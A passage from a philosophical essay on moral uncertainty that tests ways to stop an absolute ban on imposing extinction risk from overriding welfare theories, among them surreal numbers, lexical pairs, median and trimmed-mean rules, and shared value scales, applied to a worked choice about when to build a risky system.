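Baker's objection to the rule uses three prospects. Two of them offer a tiny chance of infinite good, an even smaller chance of infinite bad, and a near certainty of an enormous but finite amount of extreme suffering. The third guarantees an astronomical but finite amount of whatever is best. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of infinite good and infinite bad are two and one in a million for one of the bad gambles, and three and one in a million for the other. Subtracting the chance of infinite bad from the chance of infinite good gives one in a million for the first gamble, two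 in a million for the second, and zero for the guaranteed good. The rule requires the second gamble, however much suffering comes with it, because finite values never enter the comparison. Someone who takes infinite value literally could accept this, but it is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to repair MEC without becoming a fanatic.

### Surreal numbers

In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) attribute the problem to the usual mathematics of infinity, in which adding or subtracting any finite amount changes nothing. A fair coin that pays infinity on heads has the same expected value whether tails pays 10,000, nothing or −10,000, though anyone would prefer the higher payoff on tails. If heads instead pays the surreal infinity ω, the expected values are 0.5ω + 5,000, 0.5ω and 0.5ω − 5,000, which puts the coins in the right order.

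Surreal arithmetic can also combine positive and negative infinities, because ω − ω is 0. Chen and Rubio compare three coins that yield infinite value on heads and negative infinite value on tails, with a 50%, 90% and 10% chance of heads. Standard theory assigns none of them a value, while surreal numbers give them values of 0, 0.8ω and −0.8ω respectively.

Chen and Rubio then apply the method to a choice among gods. Zeus rewards only his followers and Apollo rewards only atheists, and each damns everyone else, while Athena rewards everyone. Each reward is worth ω, each damnation −ω, and an ordinary life without gods 100. If an agent's credences are 50% in Zeus, 30% in Athena, 10% in Apollo and 10% in no god, following Zeus is worth 0.7ω + 10 and atheism −0.1ω + 10. If the credences are instead 10%, 20%, 20% and 50%, atheism is better, at 0.3ω + 50 compared with 0.1ω + 50 for following Zeus.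 They conclude that the Wager can't bypass the evidence, since the best choice depends on the agent's credence in each god.

In the running example, let a violation of either the ban or the duty score −ω.

| Option | Duty at 1% | Duty at 2% | Duty at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 59 − 0.02ω | 58 − 0.02ω | 57 − 0.02ω |
| Delay | 79.3 − 0.02ω | 78.6 − 0.02ω | 77.9 − 0.02ω |
| Never | 19 − 0.01ω | 19 − 0.02ω | 19 − 0.03ω |
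| Winner | Never | Delay | Delay |

MEC can again rank the options, and the theories with infinite stakes again determine the ranking. Welfare decides between Never and Delay only in the middle column, where the two credences are exactly equal.

Chen and Rubio regard this dominance as an advantage in their own subject. They imagine Theresa, who has 60% credence in Odin and 40% in Ra, each offering an afterlife worth ω. No amount of money would get her to switch to Ra, since she would lose 0.2ω in expected value. A finite theory can't describe her, because it implies that a large enough bribe would always work. The dominance of infinite value makes for a good model of Theresa, but it also lets the ban override welfare when the decision-maker thinks the ban is almost certainly false.

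Surreal numbers also allow infinities of different sizes, so a small credence can again decide the outcome. In another of Chen and Rubio's examples, the agent gives Zeus 50% and Apollo 10%, but Apollo's reward is of a higher order of infinity, so atheism wins. Likewise, if withholding a life-saving technology scored −ω² and imposing an extinction risk scored −ω, Never would lose at any nonzero credence in the duty not to withhold it, even one in a billion. If the sizes were reversed, Never would win however strongly the agent believed in that duty. It is hard to see what evidence could show her which infinity is larger.

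### Lexical pairs

Hájek also rebuilds the Wager with lexical pairs, in which heavenly value outranks earthly value. With ordinary credences, each entry in an option's expected value is a finite weighted average, so the expected value is always defined. If the first entry represents violations of the duty, and the duty has 1% credence, Proceed gets (−0.02, 59), Delay gets (−0.02, 79.3) and Never gets (−0.01, 19). Never wins because its first entry is the highest, and it also wins with surreal numbers.

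These pairs count a violation of the ban and a violation of the duty as −1 each, but neither theory implies that the two are equally grave. If withholding the technology were three times as grave as imposing the risk, Never's first entry would be −0.03 and Delay would rank highest. Using surreal numbers requires the same kind of comparison. The rule that compares probabilities seems to avoid it, but implicitly treats all infinite stakes as equal.

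The two methods differ when a credence is infinitesimal, meaning above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Suppose she gives the ban a credence of 1/ω and no credence to the duty. On the surreal scale, the ban takes only 1/ω × ω = 1 point off Delay, so Delay still wins easily. With the pairs, Delay's first entry is still below Never's zero, so Never wins.

Hájek sets two conditions for a successful repair of Pascal's Wager. The infinite good must still override everything finite, and a smaller chance of it must be worth less than a larger one. Surreal numbers and lexical pairs meet both conditions. Meeting the second restores the ranking of options, and meeting the first makes theories with infinite stakes dominate.

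### Which versions of the ban keep their veto

The three methods agree when all infinite stakes are the same size. The table gives each theory's infinite term at 2% credence, including the background risks but not the duty to rescue. The last column shows how much credence in that duty is needed to overturn Never.

| Theory held at 2% | Proceed | Delay | Never | Winner | Duty overturns Never at |
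|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ban | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0 | Never | 2% |
| Graded ban | −0.002 | −0.0004 | 0 | Never | 0.04% |
| Extinction infinitely bad | −0.0022 | −0.0006 | −0.001 | Delay | Never has already lost |

As long as she gives the flat ban more credence than the duty to rescue, the ban still decides her choice after every repair. With several absolute theories in play, she would have to add up her credence in those that forbid building, do the same for those that forbid refusing, and compare the totals.

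The graded ban is much weaker. It counts Delay as only 2% of a full violation, while the duty counts Never as a complete one, so the duty prevails if it has more than a fiftieth of the ban's credence. It is odd that the more reasonable theory has less influence. The graded ban could recover most of its strength if it counted every imposed risk as a full violation and added a little more for larger risks, but it would then behave almost like the flat ban.

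If extinction itself is infinitely bad, the theory still determines the choice, but it favours whichever option has the lowest total risk, however small the margin, rather than always favouring Never. Delay wins here because the system removes four percentage points of other risk and adds two. If it removed only one, the total risk would be 6% for Delay and 5% for Never, and Never would win even if the system could cure every disease.

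## Can the absolute theory be left out of the calculation?

Surreal numbers and lexical pairs allow the options to be ranked again, but the flat ban still determines the ranking as long as the decision-maker believes it more than the duty to rescue. She could instead drop the ban from the calculation and divide its 2% between the two welfare theories in proportion to her credence in each. Our stipulated numbers then give Proceed 61.2, Delay 81.6 and Never 19.4, so Delay ranks first. But she needs a reason to drop a theory that she thinks may be true.

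### Giving the ban no credence

Ross suggests that someone who obeys a fanatical theory made her mistake earlier, when she gave it an ordinary positive credence. If her credence had been zero, the theory would have dropped out of the sum. He also allows an infinitesimal credence, which would stop the ban from automatically overriding the other theories on the surreal scale but not in lexical pairs.

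MacAskill and colleagues find it deeply implausible to give absolutism zero or infinitesimal credence. A person with zero credence in it could never change her mind, yet she would have reason to believe it a little if all her intellectual peers came to accept it after long reflection, or if God announced that it was true. Infinitesimal credences depart from standard Bayesianism, which uses only real numbers. They also seem overconfident, given that Kant and Anscombe were absolutists on some readings.

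Kant's and Anscombe's testimony supports absolute rules in general more strongly than it supports this one, since a rule against murder or lying is very different from a rule against adding any risk of extinction. That may justify a credence below 2%, but not a credence of zero. Ross's own reason for the low credence is also odd, because the trouble a theory causes for a decision rule isn't evidence that the theory is false.

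Incoherence would be a better reason to leave the theory out, because a person can be certain that no contradictory theory is true. Smith and Jackson's case of the two skiers comes close to showing that absolutism is incoherent, but it doesn't apply to the ban, because the ban's risk threshold is zero. The zero threshold makes the ban implausible, but the ban could still be true.

### Leaving out what one knows to be false

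According to knowledge-first decision theory, a person can ignore any possibility she knows is false, even if her credence in it is above zero. The victim of Pascal's mugger plausibly knows that the mugger has no godlike powers, so she can keep her wallet without calculating anything. This approach avoids the reply to Ross, because a decision-maker who knows that the ban is false can leave it out and still keep her 2% credence in it. Delay would then be the best option.

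Baker argues that nobody is in that position, because claiming to know that every absolutist theory is false is as overconfident as giving them all a credence of zero. He makes a similar point about longtermism, the view that many present choices matter enormously because they affect countless future people. Longtermism arguably follows from a version of consequentialism that adds up everyone's welfare, and we don't know that this version is false. So even if the decision-maker could exclude the ban, other theories with huge stakes would remain.

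Amplified theories, the scaled-up versions of ordinary ones, are even harder to exclude. The mugger's story explains what his victim sees less well than the possibility that he is lying. But an amplified theory is as simple as the original and explains just as much. Baker concludes that only raw intuition could distinguish them, and that intuition can't rule out every amplification. For example, if some form of contractualism is true, acting in ways that one can justify to each person might simply be incredibly important.

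Baker's other argument, which he credits to Sebastian Liu, uses Timothy Williamson's idea that knowledge needs a margin for error. If a hall contains exactly fifty people and someone judges at a glance that it contains at least fifty, she is right but doesn't know it, because she would have judged the same with forty-nine. Suppose the decision-maker considers versions of the ban that set a finite penalty for adding any risk. At 2% credence, such a version puts Never first if the penalty is above 3,050 points. If she dismisses a version with a penalty of 3,050.01 as fanatical, she could easily have dismissed one with a penalty of 3,049.99. That one isn't fanatical and may be true, so her judgment is too unreliable to count as knowledge.

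This argument protects only versions close to the line, and they do little harm. With a penalty of 3,051 points, Never leads Delay by only 0.02. A penalty of ten million is far from the line, so Baker has to rely on the point about amplifications for such versions. I find that point, together with the charge of overconfidence, strong enough against someone who is only 98% sure that the ban is false, since she is wrong about such things one time in fifty if her credences are accurate.

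Knowledge also requires truth. If the ban is true, she doesn't know that it is false, so knowledge-first theory doesn't permit her to ignore it. Whether she may leave it out therefore depends partly on whether it is true, which she is unsure about. Harman's view has a similar implication.

### Ignoring small probabilities

A simpler policy treats any probability below some threshold as zero, without claiming to know anything. Baker considers it while discussing Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, in which a risk function adjusts probabilities to reflect a person's attitude to risk. He argues that the function must reduce small probabilities to zero, because if it only shrinks them, a theory with large enough stakes still decides the outcome.

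Ordinary risk aversion would make the ban more influential, because breaking it carries a small chance of a terrible wrong rather than a small chance of a great good. One of Buchak's example functions squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. A 2% chance of the worst outcome then gets a weight of 1 − 0.98², or about 4%.

Baker summarizes three objections to ignoring small probabilities altogether:

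- Yoaav Isaacs objects that the policy treats terrible lotteries as sure wins. A near-certain penny with a tiny chance of doom counts as a certain penny.
- Petra Kosonen argues that it either violates dominance, the principle that one should prefer an option that is sometimes better and never worse, or leaves a person open to a money pump, a series of trades that she accepts one by one and that leave her worse off overall.
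- Pietro Cibinel argues that it either fails to prevent fanaticism or produces cycles, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Isaacs's objection is especially awkward here because the threshold would have to be very high to exclude a 2% credence, which is about the chance of drawing one named card from a full pack. If the decision-maker applied the same threshold to facts, she would also have to ignore the 2% risk of extinction that Delay adds. The five projects from the first section, each with a 2% risk, would all count as safe, although together they carry a 9.6% risk. She could apply the threshold only to moral theories, but then she would have to explain why a 2% chance that an act is gravely wrong matters less than a 2% chance that it kills everyone.

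A low threshold does have an effect if the theory treats extinction itself as infinitely bad. Leaving other causes of extinction aside, Delay leads to the infinite loss only if the theory is true and the system causes extinction. The probability of both is 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. For Proceed, it is 1 in 500. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 therefore removes Delay's infinite penalty but not Proceed's, and Delay wins. The same threshold makes no difference if the theory is a flat ban, because Delay is certain to violate the ban if the theory is true. The relevant probability is then the full 2%, and Never wins unless the threshold is higher than that.

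The policy also needs a rule for counting theories. If the decision-maker divides the ban into thirty slightly different versions, each has a credence below 0.07%, and a threshold of 0.1% would remove them all. But she could also remove the present-people theory by dividing it finely enough. Applying the threshold to the total credence in theories that forbid building the system would be more sensible. That total is 2%, so the ban would stay in the calculation.

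### Following the most credible theory

The decision-maker could also stop averaging and follow the theory she finds most credible, an approach called My Favourite Theory. She would then choose Proceed, because the present-people theory has 60% of her credence. The ban has no influence at 2%, but it would determine her choice if she gave it 34% and each of the others 33%.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, rejects My Favourite Theory, which he and Olle Torpman defended in 2014. He still thinks most of the usual objections to it fail. One of them is that it ignores stakes. Suppose someone slightly favours one theory over another. Going up scores 5 on her favourite theory and 1 on the other, while going down scores 4 on both. My Favourite Theory requires going up, which gains one point on her favourite theory and loses three on the other. In the running example,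 it likewise requires Proceed, which beats Delay by 30 points on the present-people theory but loses by 100 on the future-generations theory.

Gustafsson replies that this objection depends on an exchange rate between theories, and moral theories typically don't include one. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average well-being, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. If one unit of each counted equally, the average view would have almost no influence on most choices, and any other rate seems arbitrary. If he is right, there is no fact about whether the ban's stakes are larger than those of the welfare theories, so the ban loses the advantage that gave it a veto. By the same reasoning, though, Delay's 100 points can't outweigh Proceed's 30.

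A second objection, from MacAskill and Ord, is that splitting the present-people theory into two doctrines changes the recommendation to Delay. Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two theories count as versions of one only if the person is certain that she will never face a choice where they disagree. By this test the two doctrines are separate theories, since they disagree about another choice, so Delay is the right answer.

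MacAskill offers a counterexample to this test. Suppose someone is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to worse-off people, but is unsure how much more. Her credence is spread over many versions, and each gets less of it than utilitarianism does. She must then follow utilitarianism, even if every version of prioritarianism recommends something else. Gustafsson answers that if the versions belong together, there must be some principle for grouping them, which My Favourite Theory could adopt. If they don't, the objection relies on choosing the option most likely to be right, and he and Torpman argue that this leads to a form of money pump. The reply is fair, but it leaves the decision-maker without an answer until someone finds the grouping principle. She would also have to decide whether flat and graded bans are one theory or two.

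Gustafsson abandoned the view for a different reason, which does not depend on comparing stakes. Suppose a person gives two theories equal credence and knows that a new argument will soon raise her credence in one of them to 60%, though she doesn't know which. She will then choose between an option worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. My Favourite Theory requires the first option whichever theory the argument favours.

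If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the new argument favours it, so following My Favourite Theory has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Taking the other option each time is certain to yield 4. By symmetry, the figures are the same if the second theory is true. She is therefore sure, before the argument arrives, that her plan has a lower expected value than another available plan, whichever theory is true. Each expected value is calculated within a single theory, so the exchange-rate reply doesn't help.

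Gustafsson concedes that it may seem strange for the choice she faces to depend on what she learns, and he constructs a more complex case that avoids this. He extends the argument to other approaches that avoid comparing stakes, including the Borda rule, which scores options by their rank. Someone who adopts My Favourite Theory to escape the ban therefore has to accept a policy that she can see is worse by the standards of every theory she takes seriously, though the argument doesn't show that Proceed is wrong in any single choice.

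### Medians and trimmed means

Expected choiceworthiness is an average, so one extreme value can distort it. Statisticians often deal with this problem by using the median or by removing the highest and lowest values before averaging. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, adapt both methods to moral theories. They illustrate the problem with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the left-hand room. The robot has 99% credence in utilitarianism, which scores left at −1 and right at −2, and 1% credence in a deontological theory, which scores left at −10,000 and right at −1,000. The weighted sums are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right, although the theory it is nearly certain of favours left.

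Both methods begin by listing the theories in order of the score they give an option, from lowest to highest. The weighted median is the score given by the theory m for which

Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ₘ₎ C(Tᵢ) ≤ 1/2 and Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₘ₎ C(Tᵢ) ≤ 1/2.

A theory gives the median score if the theories with lower scores have at most half the credence between them, and so do those with higher scores. If two theories meet this condition, the median is halfway between their scores. The k-trimmed mean removes theories from the lowest score upward for as long as their total credence is at most k, does the same from the highest score downward, and then takes the credence-weighted sum of the rest. The share k must be at least zero and less than one half, and at zero the method is the same as MEC. Under both methods, one chooses the option with the highest result. With a 10% trim, the robot ignores the deontological theory and goes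 left.

The definitions require real-number scores, so strictly we should replace the ban's score of minus infinity with a very large finite penalty. This makes no difference when the ban drops out of the calculation.

| Method | Proceed | Delay | Never | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trim (MEC) | −∞ | −∞ | 19 | Never |
| 2% trim | 60 | 80 | 19 | Delay |
| 40% trim | 60 | 42 | 0 | Proceed |
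| Median | 100 | 70 | 0 | Proceed |

The 2% trim removes the ban's scores for Proceed and Delay but keeps both welfare theories. The 40% trim also removes the future-generations theory, including its score of 100 for Delay. The formula doesn't rescale the remaining credences to add up to 1, although the robot example appears to do so. Rescaling wouldn't change the winner in any row.

The median chooses Proceed because the present-people theory has more than half the credence. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that, in such cases, the median gives no weight to any other theory, however high the stakes. If Proceed scored 71 instead of 100 on the present-people theory, it would beat Delay by one point there and lose by 100 on the future-generations theory, and the median would still choose it. Unlike My Favourite Theory, though, the median isn't affected by splitting the present-people theory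 into two versions that give the same scores here.

The ban can influence the median without having a veto. If its credence grows at the expense of the present-people theory, the winner changes from Proceed to Delay when the ban reaches 12%, because the present-people theory then loses its majority. The winner changes to Never only when the ban reaches 50%. This is more reasonable than a veto, although an absolutist would point out that it permits an act she thinks is 49% likely to be absolutely forbidden.

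### From a veto to a cut-off

Szabo and colleagues use these methods to define fanaticism formally. They call a group of theories dominant if a method ranks the options the same way using only that group as it does using all the theories, but ranks them differently using only the remaining theories. A method is k-fanatical if, for any starting theories and options, we can add a group of theories with a total credence of at most k that is then dominant. It is Pascalian if this holds for every k between 0 and one half.

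Under MEC with minus infinity, the ban is dominant at 2%. The overall ranking is the same as the ban's own, with Never first and Delay and Proceed tied, whereas the welfare theories alone would put Delay first and Never last. Dominance is slightly narrower than a veto because it concerns the whole ranking. If the flat ban had a huge finite penalty instead, Never would still win, but the welfare theories would put Delay above Proceed, so the ban would no longer be dominant.

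The definition also requires domination to be possible from any starting point. Suppose two theories have equal credence and opposite preferences, and a third theory with 1% credence breaks the tie. Szabo and colleagues don't regard this as fanaticism, because a tie-breaker is reasonable and would have no effect if the other theories weren't balanced.

They prove that MEC is Pascalian by constructing a theory whose scores are divided by its own credence. MEC multiplies those scores by the credence, which cancels the division, so the theory has the same influence however little anyone believes it. In the running example, a theory with a credence of one in a million could force any ranking of the options if its scores were about 164 million points apart. Choosing the option with the best worst score is also Pascalian, because it ignores credence. The median isn't fanatical for any k below one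 half. The k-trimmed mean is fanatical for theories with a total credence above k, but not for those with a total credence of k or less.

Trimming therefore replaces the veto with a cut-off. With a 2% trim, the ban has no effect on Proceed or Delay at a credence of 2%. At 2.1% it exceeds the trimmed share, and because the method doesn't remove part of a theory, the ban applies in full. If adding any risk carries a penalty of ten million points, Delay's score falls from about 80 to about −210,000. One mildly persuasive article could raise the credence enough to move the decision-maker from building the system later to never building it.

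The cut-off applies to the combined credence in extreme theories. Suppose she also gives 1% to another absolute theory that forbids building the system, such as one on which creating artificial minds is always wrong. Together the two theories have 3%, so a 2% trim can remove only one, and the other keeps Never in first place. But trimming does break the tie created by the absolute duty to rescue, which left all three options at minus infinity. If she gives that duty 1%, a 2% trim removes the duty's score for Never and the ban's scores for Proceed and Delay. Delay then wins with 79.3 points, compared with 59 for Proceed and 19 for Never.

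She still has to choose k. Szabo and colleagues take no position on what counts as a low credence, and suggest that a moderate trim is likely to be the best compromise between ignoring stakes and letting them dominate. The analogy with statistics doesn't help much, because statisticians trim outliers partly in case they are measurement errors, whereas the ban's extreme score accurately represents how wrong building the system would be if the ban were true. Szabo and colleagues' robot acts for a society, and its credences represent how widely people support each theory, so a trim works like a minimum share of the vote for entering parliament. They say their results apply equally to one person's doubts, but someone deciding for herself has no voters to be fair to, and if she knows how the three options score, she can get any of them by choosing the trim.

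## What if the other theories count extinction on the same scale as the ban?

Trimming, the median and My Favourite Theory stop the ban from deciding every choice by ignoring part of what the decision-maker believes or part of what is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues suggest a way to keep the full weighted sum without the veto. When we wrote the ban's penalty as the first number of a pair and every welfare score as the second, we assumed that a given benefit matters equally on every theory. Since no benefit can make up for breaking the ban, its penalty then had to outrank everything on the welfare theories. We could assume instead that the forbidden act is equally bad on every theory and that the theories differ over how much the benefits matter.

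In Doug's case, the usual comparison makes saving ten lives equally important on utilitarianism and absolutism, so a lie is infinitely worse on absolutism than on utilitarianism. The alternative makes a lie equally bad on both. Absolutism can still forbid lying to save any number of lives, by using lives saved only to break ties between options that involve equally many lies. But on utilitarianism, saving a life outweighs many lies, so lives saved count in the first number of the pair.

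MacAskill and colleagues find the usual comparison more plausible but aren't certain of it, so they suggest that Doug split his credence in utilitarianism between two versions. One gives saving lives the same value as absolutism does, and the other counts lying as just as wrong as absolutism does.

| Theory | Score for lying | Score for not lying |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism matched on lives | (0, 9.9) | (0, 0) |
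| Utilitarianism matched on lying | (99, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Absolutism, at 1% credence | (−1, 10) | (0, 0) |

If Doug's credence in the version matched on lying is q, the first number for lying is 99q − 0.01, and the first number for not lying is 0. He should therefore lie if q is at least 0.01/99, or about 0.0101%. At exactly that credence the first numbers tie, but the second number is higher for lying. This threshold is one 99th of his credence in absolutism and about one ten-thousandth of his credence in utilitarianism.

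The 99 is the net utilitarian gain divided by the loss from the lie. If saving ten lives scores 10 and the lie subtracts 0.1, the net gain is 9.9, or 99 times the loss. But MacAskill and colleagues describe the case with a loss of 0.01. The net gain is then 9.99, or 999 times the loss, so Doug needs only one-999th as much credence in the matched version as in absolutism. Either requirement is easy to meet because a utilitarian thinks the lie hardly matters.

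### The ratio of benefit to risk

Suppose that on some rival theory the benefit of Proceed is r times as large as the cost of the extinction risk it adds. We match this theory to the ban by scoring that risk as −1 on both. In the first number of the pair, Proceed then gets r − 1 on the rival theory and −1 on the ban. With credence q in the matched rival and p in the ban, Proceed's expected first number is q(r − 1) − p, while Never's is 0. Proceed beats Never if

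q(r − 1) > p.

In Doug's case, r is 100 with the table's figures. The next table applies the condition to the running example's 2% credence in the ban. These thresholds, and the other sums below for the running example, are calculated from its stipulated numbers, not taken from the cited works.

| r | Proceed's score on the matched rival | Credence in the rival needed for Proceed to beat Never |
|---|---|---|
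| 100 | 99 | Above about 0.02% |
| 2 | 1 | Above 2% |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | Above 20% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | None is enough |

When r is below 1, the rival theory, like the ban, counts against Proceed. If she gives 10% credence to a matched rival with an r of 0.5, Proceed's first number falls from −0.02 to −0.07, as it would if her credence in the ban rose to 7%.

### Why extinction differs from lying

A ratio of 100 is easy to reach when the forbidden act is a white lie, but extinction is a catastrophe on almost any theory that gives weight to welfare. Suppose the badness of a risk is proportional to its probability. Then r is the benefit, as a fraction of the value extinction would destroy, divided by the added risk. With Proceed's 10% risk, r exceeds 1 only if the benefit is worth more than a tenth of what extinction would destroy. For r to reach 100, the benefit would have to be worth ten times everything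 extinction would destroy. Someone who counts only people now alive might think that curing every disease is worth a tenth of those people's remaining lives. It is much harder to believe that the benefit is worth a tenth of what extinction would destroy if that includes the lives of everyone who would have come later, unless the system would greatly improve those lives too.

We can work out r for the future-generations theory in the running example if we assume the system brings the same benefit whenever she builds it. Compared with Never, Proceed scores −50 and Delay scores +50. These scores fit only if the benefit is worth 75 points and extinction is worth −1,250. Proceed's 10% risk then subtracts 125 points and Delay's 2% risk subtracts 25, so r is 0.6 for Proceed and 3 for Delay. Matching this theory to the ban strengthens the case against Proceed.

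Delay does better. With an r of 3, it beats Never if she gives the matched version more than 1% credence, a small part of the 38% she gives the future-generations theory. Safety work also makes a difference here, which it would not under an infinite penalty. If it cut the added risk to 0.2%, r would rise to 30 and the required credence would fall to about 0.07%.

The drawback is that a small credence still decides the outcome. Suppose she gives 2% to the matched future-generations theory and the rest of her credence in welfare theories to unmatched ones. Delay wins, even if Proceed scores a million on the present-people theory, because unmatched scores only break ties. This problem doesn't show up in Doug's case because both versions of utilitarianism tell him to lie. In the running example the welfare theories disagree, so the result depends on which of them she matches to the ban.

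### Where should the theories agree?

Under a flat ban, the risks added by Proceed and Delay are equally wrong, but on the future-generations theory Proceed's risk is five times as bad as Delay's. The two theories can therefore match on one of these risks but not on both. If they match on Delay's risk, Delay beats Never only when credence in the future-generations theory is above 1%, as above. If they match on Proceed's risk, Delay's lead over Never shrinks from 2 units to 0.4, and the credence must be above 5%. A graded ban avoids this problem because its penalties also grow in proportion to the risk.

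Matching both welfare theories to the ban also requires extinction to be equally bad on both, even though only one of them counts the people who would never be born.

MacAskill and colleagues use a similar inconsistency to argue against a method that Ross and Sepielli once suggested, which uses differences that two theories agree on as a common unit. In their example, Annie and Betty have each lived 16 years and would live nine more if saved. On utilitarianism, saving Annie adds 9 points. On a prioritarian theory that takes the square root of each person's lifespan, it adds √25 − √16, or 1 point. Both theories agree that saving Betty too would double the gain, so the method equates one prioritarian point with nine utilitarian points. But if both women have already lived 64 years, saving Annie still adds 9 utilitarian points but only about 0.54 prioritarian points, so one prioritarian point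 must now be worth more than 16 utilitarian points. Sepielli has since withdrawn the proposal.

Whether Doug should lie also depends on which theory he splits. Suppose he thinks the two comparisons equally likely. If he splits his 99% credence in utilitarianism evenly between its two versions, the first number for lying is 0.495 × 99 − 0.01, or about 49, and he should lie. If he instead keeps utilitarianism fixed, with its scores in the second number, he can split his 1% credence in absolutism. On the version of absolutism matched on lives, lying still scores −1 in the first number. On the version matched on lying, it loses only 0.1 in the second number. The first number for lying is then 0.005 × (−1), or −0.005, so he shouldn't lie. His doubt about the comparison is the same in both calculations, but the answers are opposite. To choose between them, he would need a measure of choiceworthiness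 that doesn't come from either theory.

### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues argue that such a measure exists, and they compare it to mass to explain it. Some philosophers hold that facts about mass are ultimately facts about how objects compare, such as one being twice as heavy as another. On that view, a universe in which everything had double the mass would be no different from ours. Others, including Brent Mundy, hold that each object has a definite mass of its own, so the two universes would differ.

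The universal scale account applies Mundy's view to choiceworthiness. Doug's lie would have one amount of choiceworthiness if utilitarianism were true and another if absolutism were true. We can compare these amounts directly, just as we can compare an object's mass in two possible universes. So there is a fact about whether the lie is equally bad on both theories, even if Doug can't find it out. Critics of Mundy's view object to accepting abstract properties. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this objection is weaker in ethics, because it would be odd to believe in moral facts while doubting that moral properties exist.

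In correspondence with MacAskill and colleagues, Tarsney questioned whether this account fits the pairs in Doug's table, since mass has one dimension and the pairs have two. They concede that their reply about lying makes sense only on some other view, such as one on which choiceworthiness itself has several dimensions. This is awkward, because they rely on the universal scale to explain how theories can be compared at all. If choiceworthiness has only one dimension, lexical pairs can't represent the ban either. Its penalty would have to be infinite, with all the problems that brings, or finite, in which case a low enough credence in the ban would remove its influence.

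Tarsney also objected that people can give credence to moral theories that don't involve such properties. MacAskill and colleagues accept that these theories may not be comparable with the others.

### Setting credences over scales

Even if there is a fact about how the theories compare, the decision-maker has to decide how much credence to give each possible scale. Ordinary cases don't help her do this, just as they don't help with amplified theories. MacAskill and colleagues think she should weigh intuitions and theoretical arguments, as in the rest of ethics.

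Their example is Sophie, who used to think that her family's welfare mattered more than strangers' welfare and now has some credence in the view that everyone's matters equally. That view could mean strangers matter as much as her family did, or her family matters only as much as strangers did. MacAskill and colleagues think the answer depends on what changed her mind. If she came to see it as arbitrary which people happen to be close to her, she should raise strangers to her family's level. If she was drawn to the simplicity of treating everyone alike, she should lower her family to strangers' level. Either way, she changes her earlier beliefs as little as possible.

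The same approach gives some guidance about the ban. Someone might believe the ban a little because extinction seems so terrible that no benefit could compensate for risking it. Her view of the benefits has then changed more than her view of extinction, so it makes sense to match the theories on the risk. Someone else might believe the ban because she thinks nobody may gamble with everyone's life. She has added a new kind of wrong to an otherwise unchanged moral outlook, so it is more natural to match the theories on the benefits, which leaves the veto in place. The ban in the running example suits this second person better because it covers every imposed risk.

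The matched version gives sensible verdicts, but that may not be a good reason to favour it. MacAskill and colleagues deny that a comparison is wrong just because it lets one theory dominate. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but this was no reason to think the planet's destruction would be less bad. MacAskill and colleagues also hold that the stakes explain what a person should do under moral uncertainty, and not the reverse. That makes it awkward to infer the size of the ban's stakes from the conviction that a 2% credence shouldn't decide what to do.

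Hedden doubts that the scale can be set in any principled way, and like Gustafsson he points to average and total utilitarianism. If a unit of value on each view counts the same, the weighted sum favours a policy that raises the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halves average happiness, unless the person is more than 99.99999999% confident in the average view. Counting each unit on the average view for more only changes how many extra people are needed for the total view to outweigh it.

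Tarsney is more optimistic about comparing theories that share content. His example is Alice, who is certain that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does too. If her two theories agree completely about pleasure, she can use it as a common unit. The present-people and future-generations theories might be comparable in this way, because both count the welfare of people now alive. MacAskill and colleagues object that Alice must already believe that pleasure is worth the same on both theories, which is what a sceptic about comparisons denies.

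Tarsney considers uncertainty between utilitarianism and absolutism a hard case and hasn't resolved it. He also warns that two theories don't share a scale just because they value the same thing. In his example, Alex is unsure between two theories that both value pleasure, one based on moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes and the other on whatever people happen to care about. Alex has no obvious reason to think that pleasure matters equally on both. Similarly, the ban and the future-generations theory both give reasons against risking extinction, but the ban's reason is that the gamble is wrong and the other theory's reason is the loss of future lives, so it isn't obvious that the risk should get the same score on both.

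In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins proposes asking how much the decision-maker desires an option on the supposition that a theory is true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. These desires are easier to compare than the values of rival theories because they all belong to one person. Supposing the ban were true, she might want Never over Delay strongly but not infinitely, and at 2% credence the other theories could outweigh that preference. But someone else with the same credences might find that, on the same supposition, nothing could persuade her to build the system, and the ban would again override the other theories.

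## Does giving each theory an equal say remove the veto?

Any shared scale sets a size for the ban's penalty, whether the scale comes from matching the theories on extinction or from the decision-maker's own desires. If no fact settles how that penalty compares with a gain in welfare, any unit we choose will favour one theory or another. MacAskill and colleagues show this with average and total utilitarianism. If the two views are matched on worlds of one person, the total view determines the answer to almost every real question about population, while if they are matched on worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view does.

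For theories that can't be compared, they propose a principle of equal say, on which a theory's influence on what a person should do, over a wide variety of decisions, should depend only on her credence in it. To apply it, we rescale the scores so that every theory's scores have the same spread, and then take the usual sum weighted by credence. The methods below differ mainly in how they measure the spread. We calculated all sums for the running example from its stipulated numbers, rather than taking them from the cited works. When credence in the ban rises, we divide the remaining credence between the two welfare theories in the same 60 to 38 ratio.

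### Equal ranges

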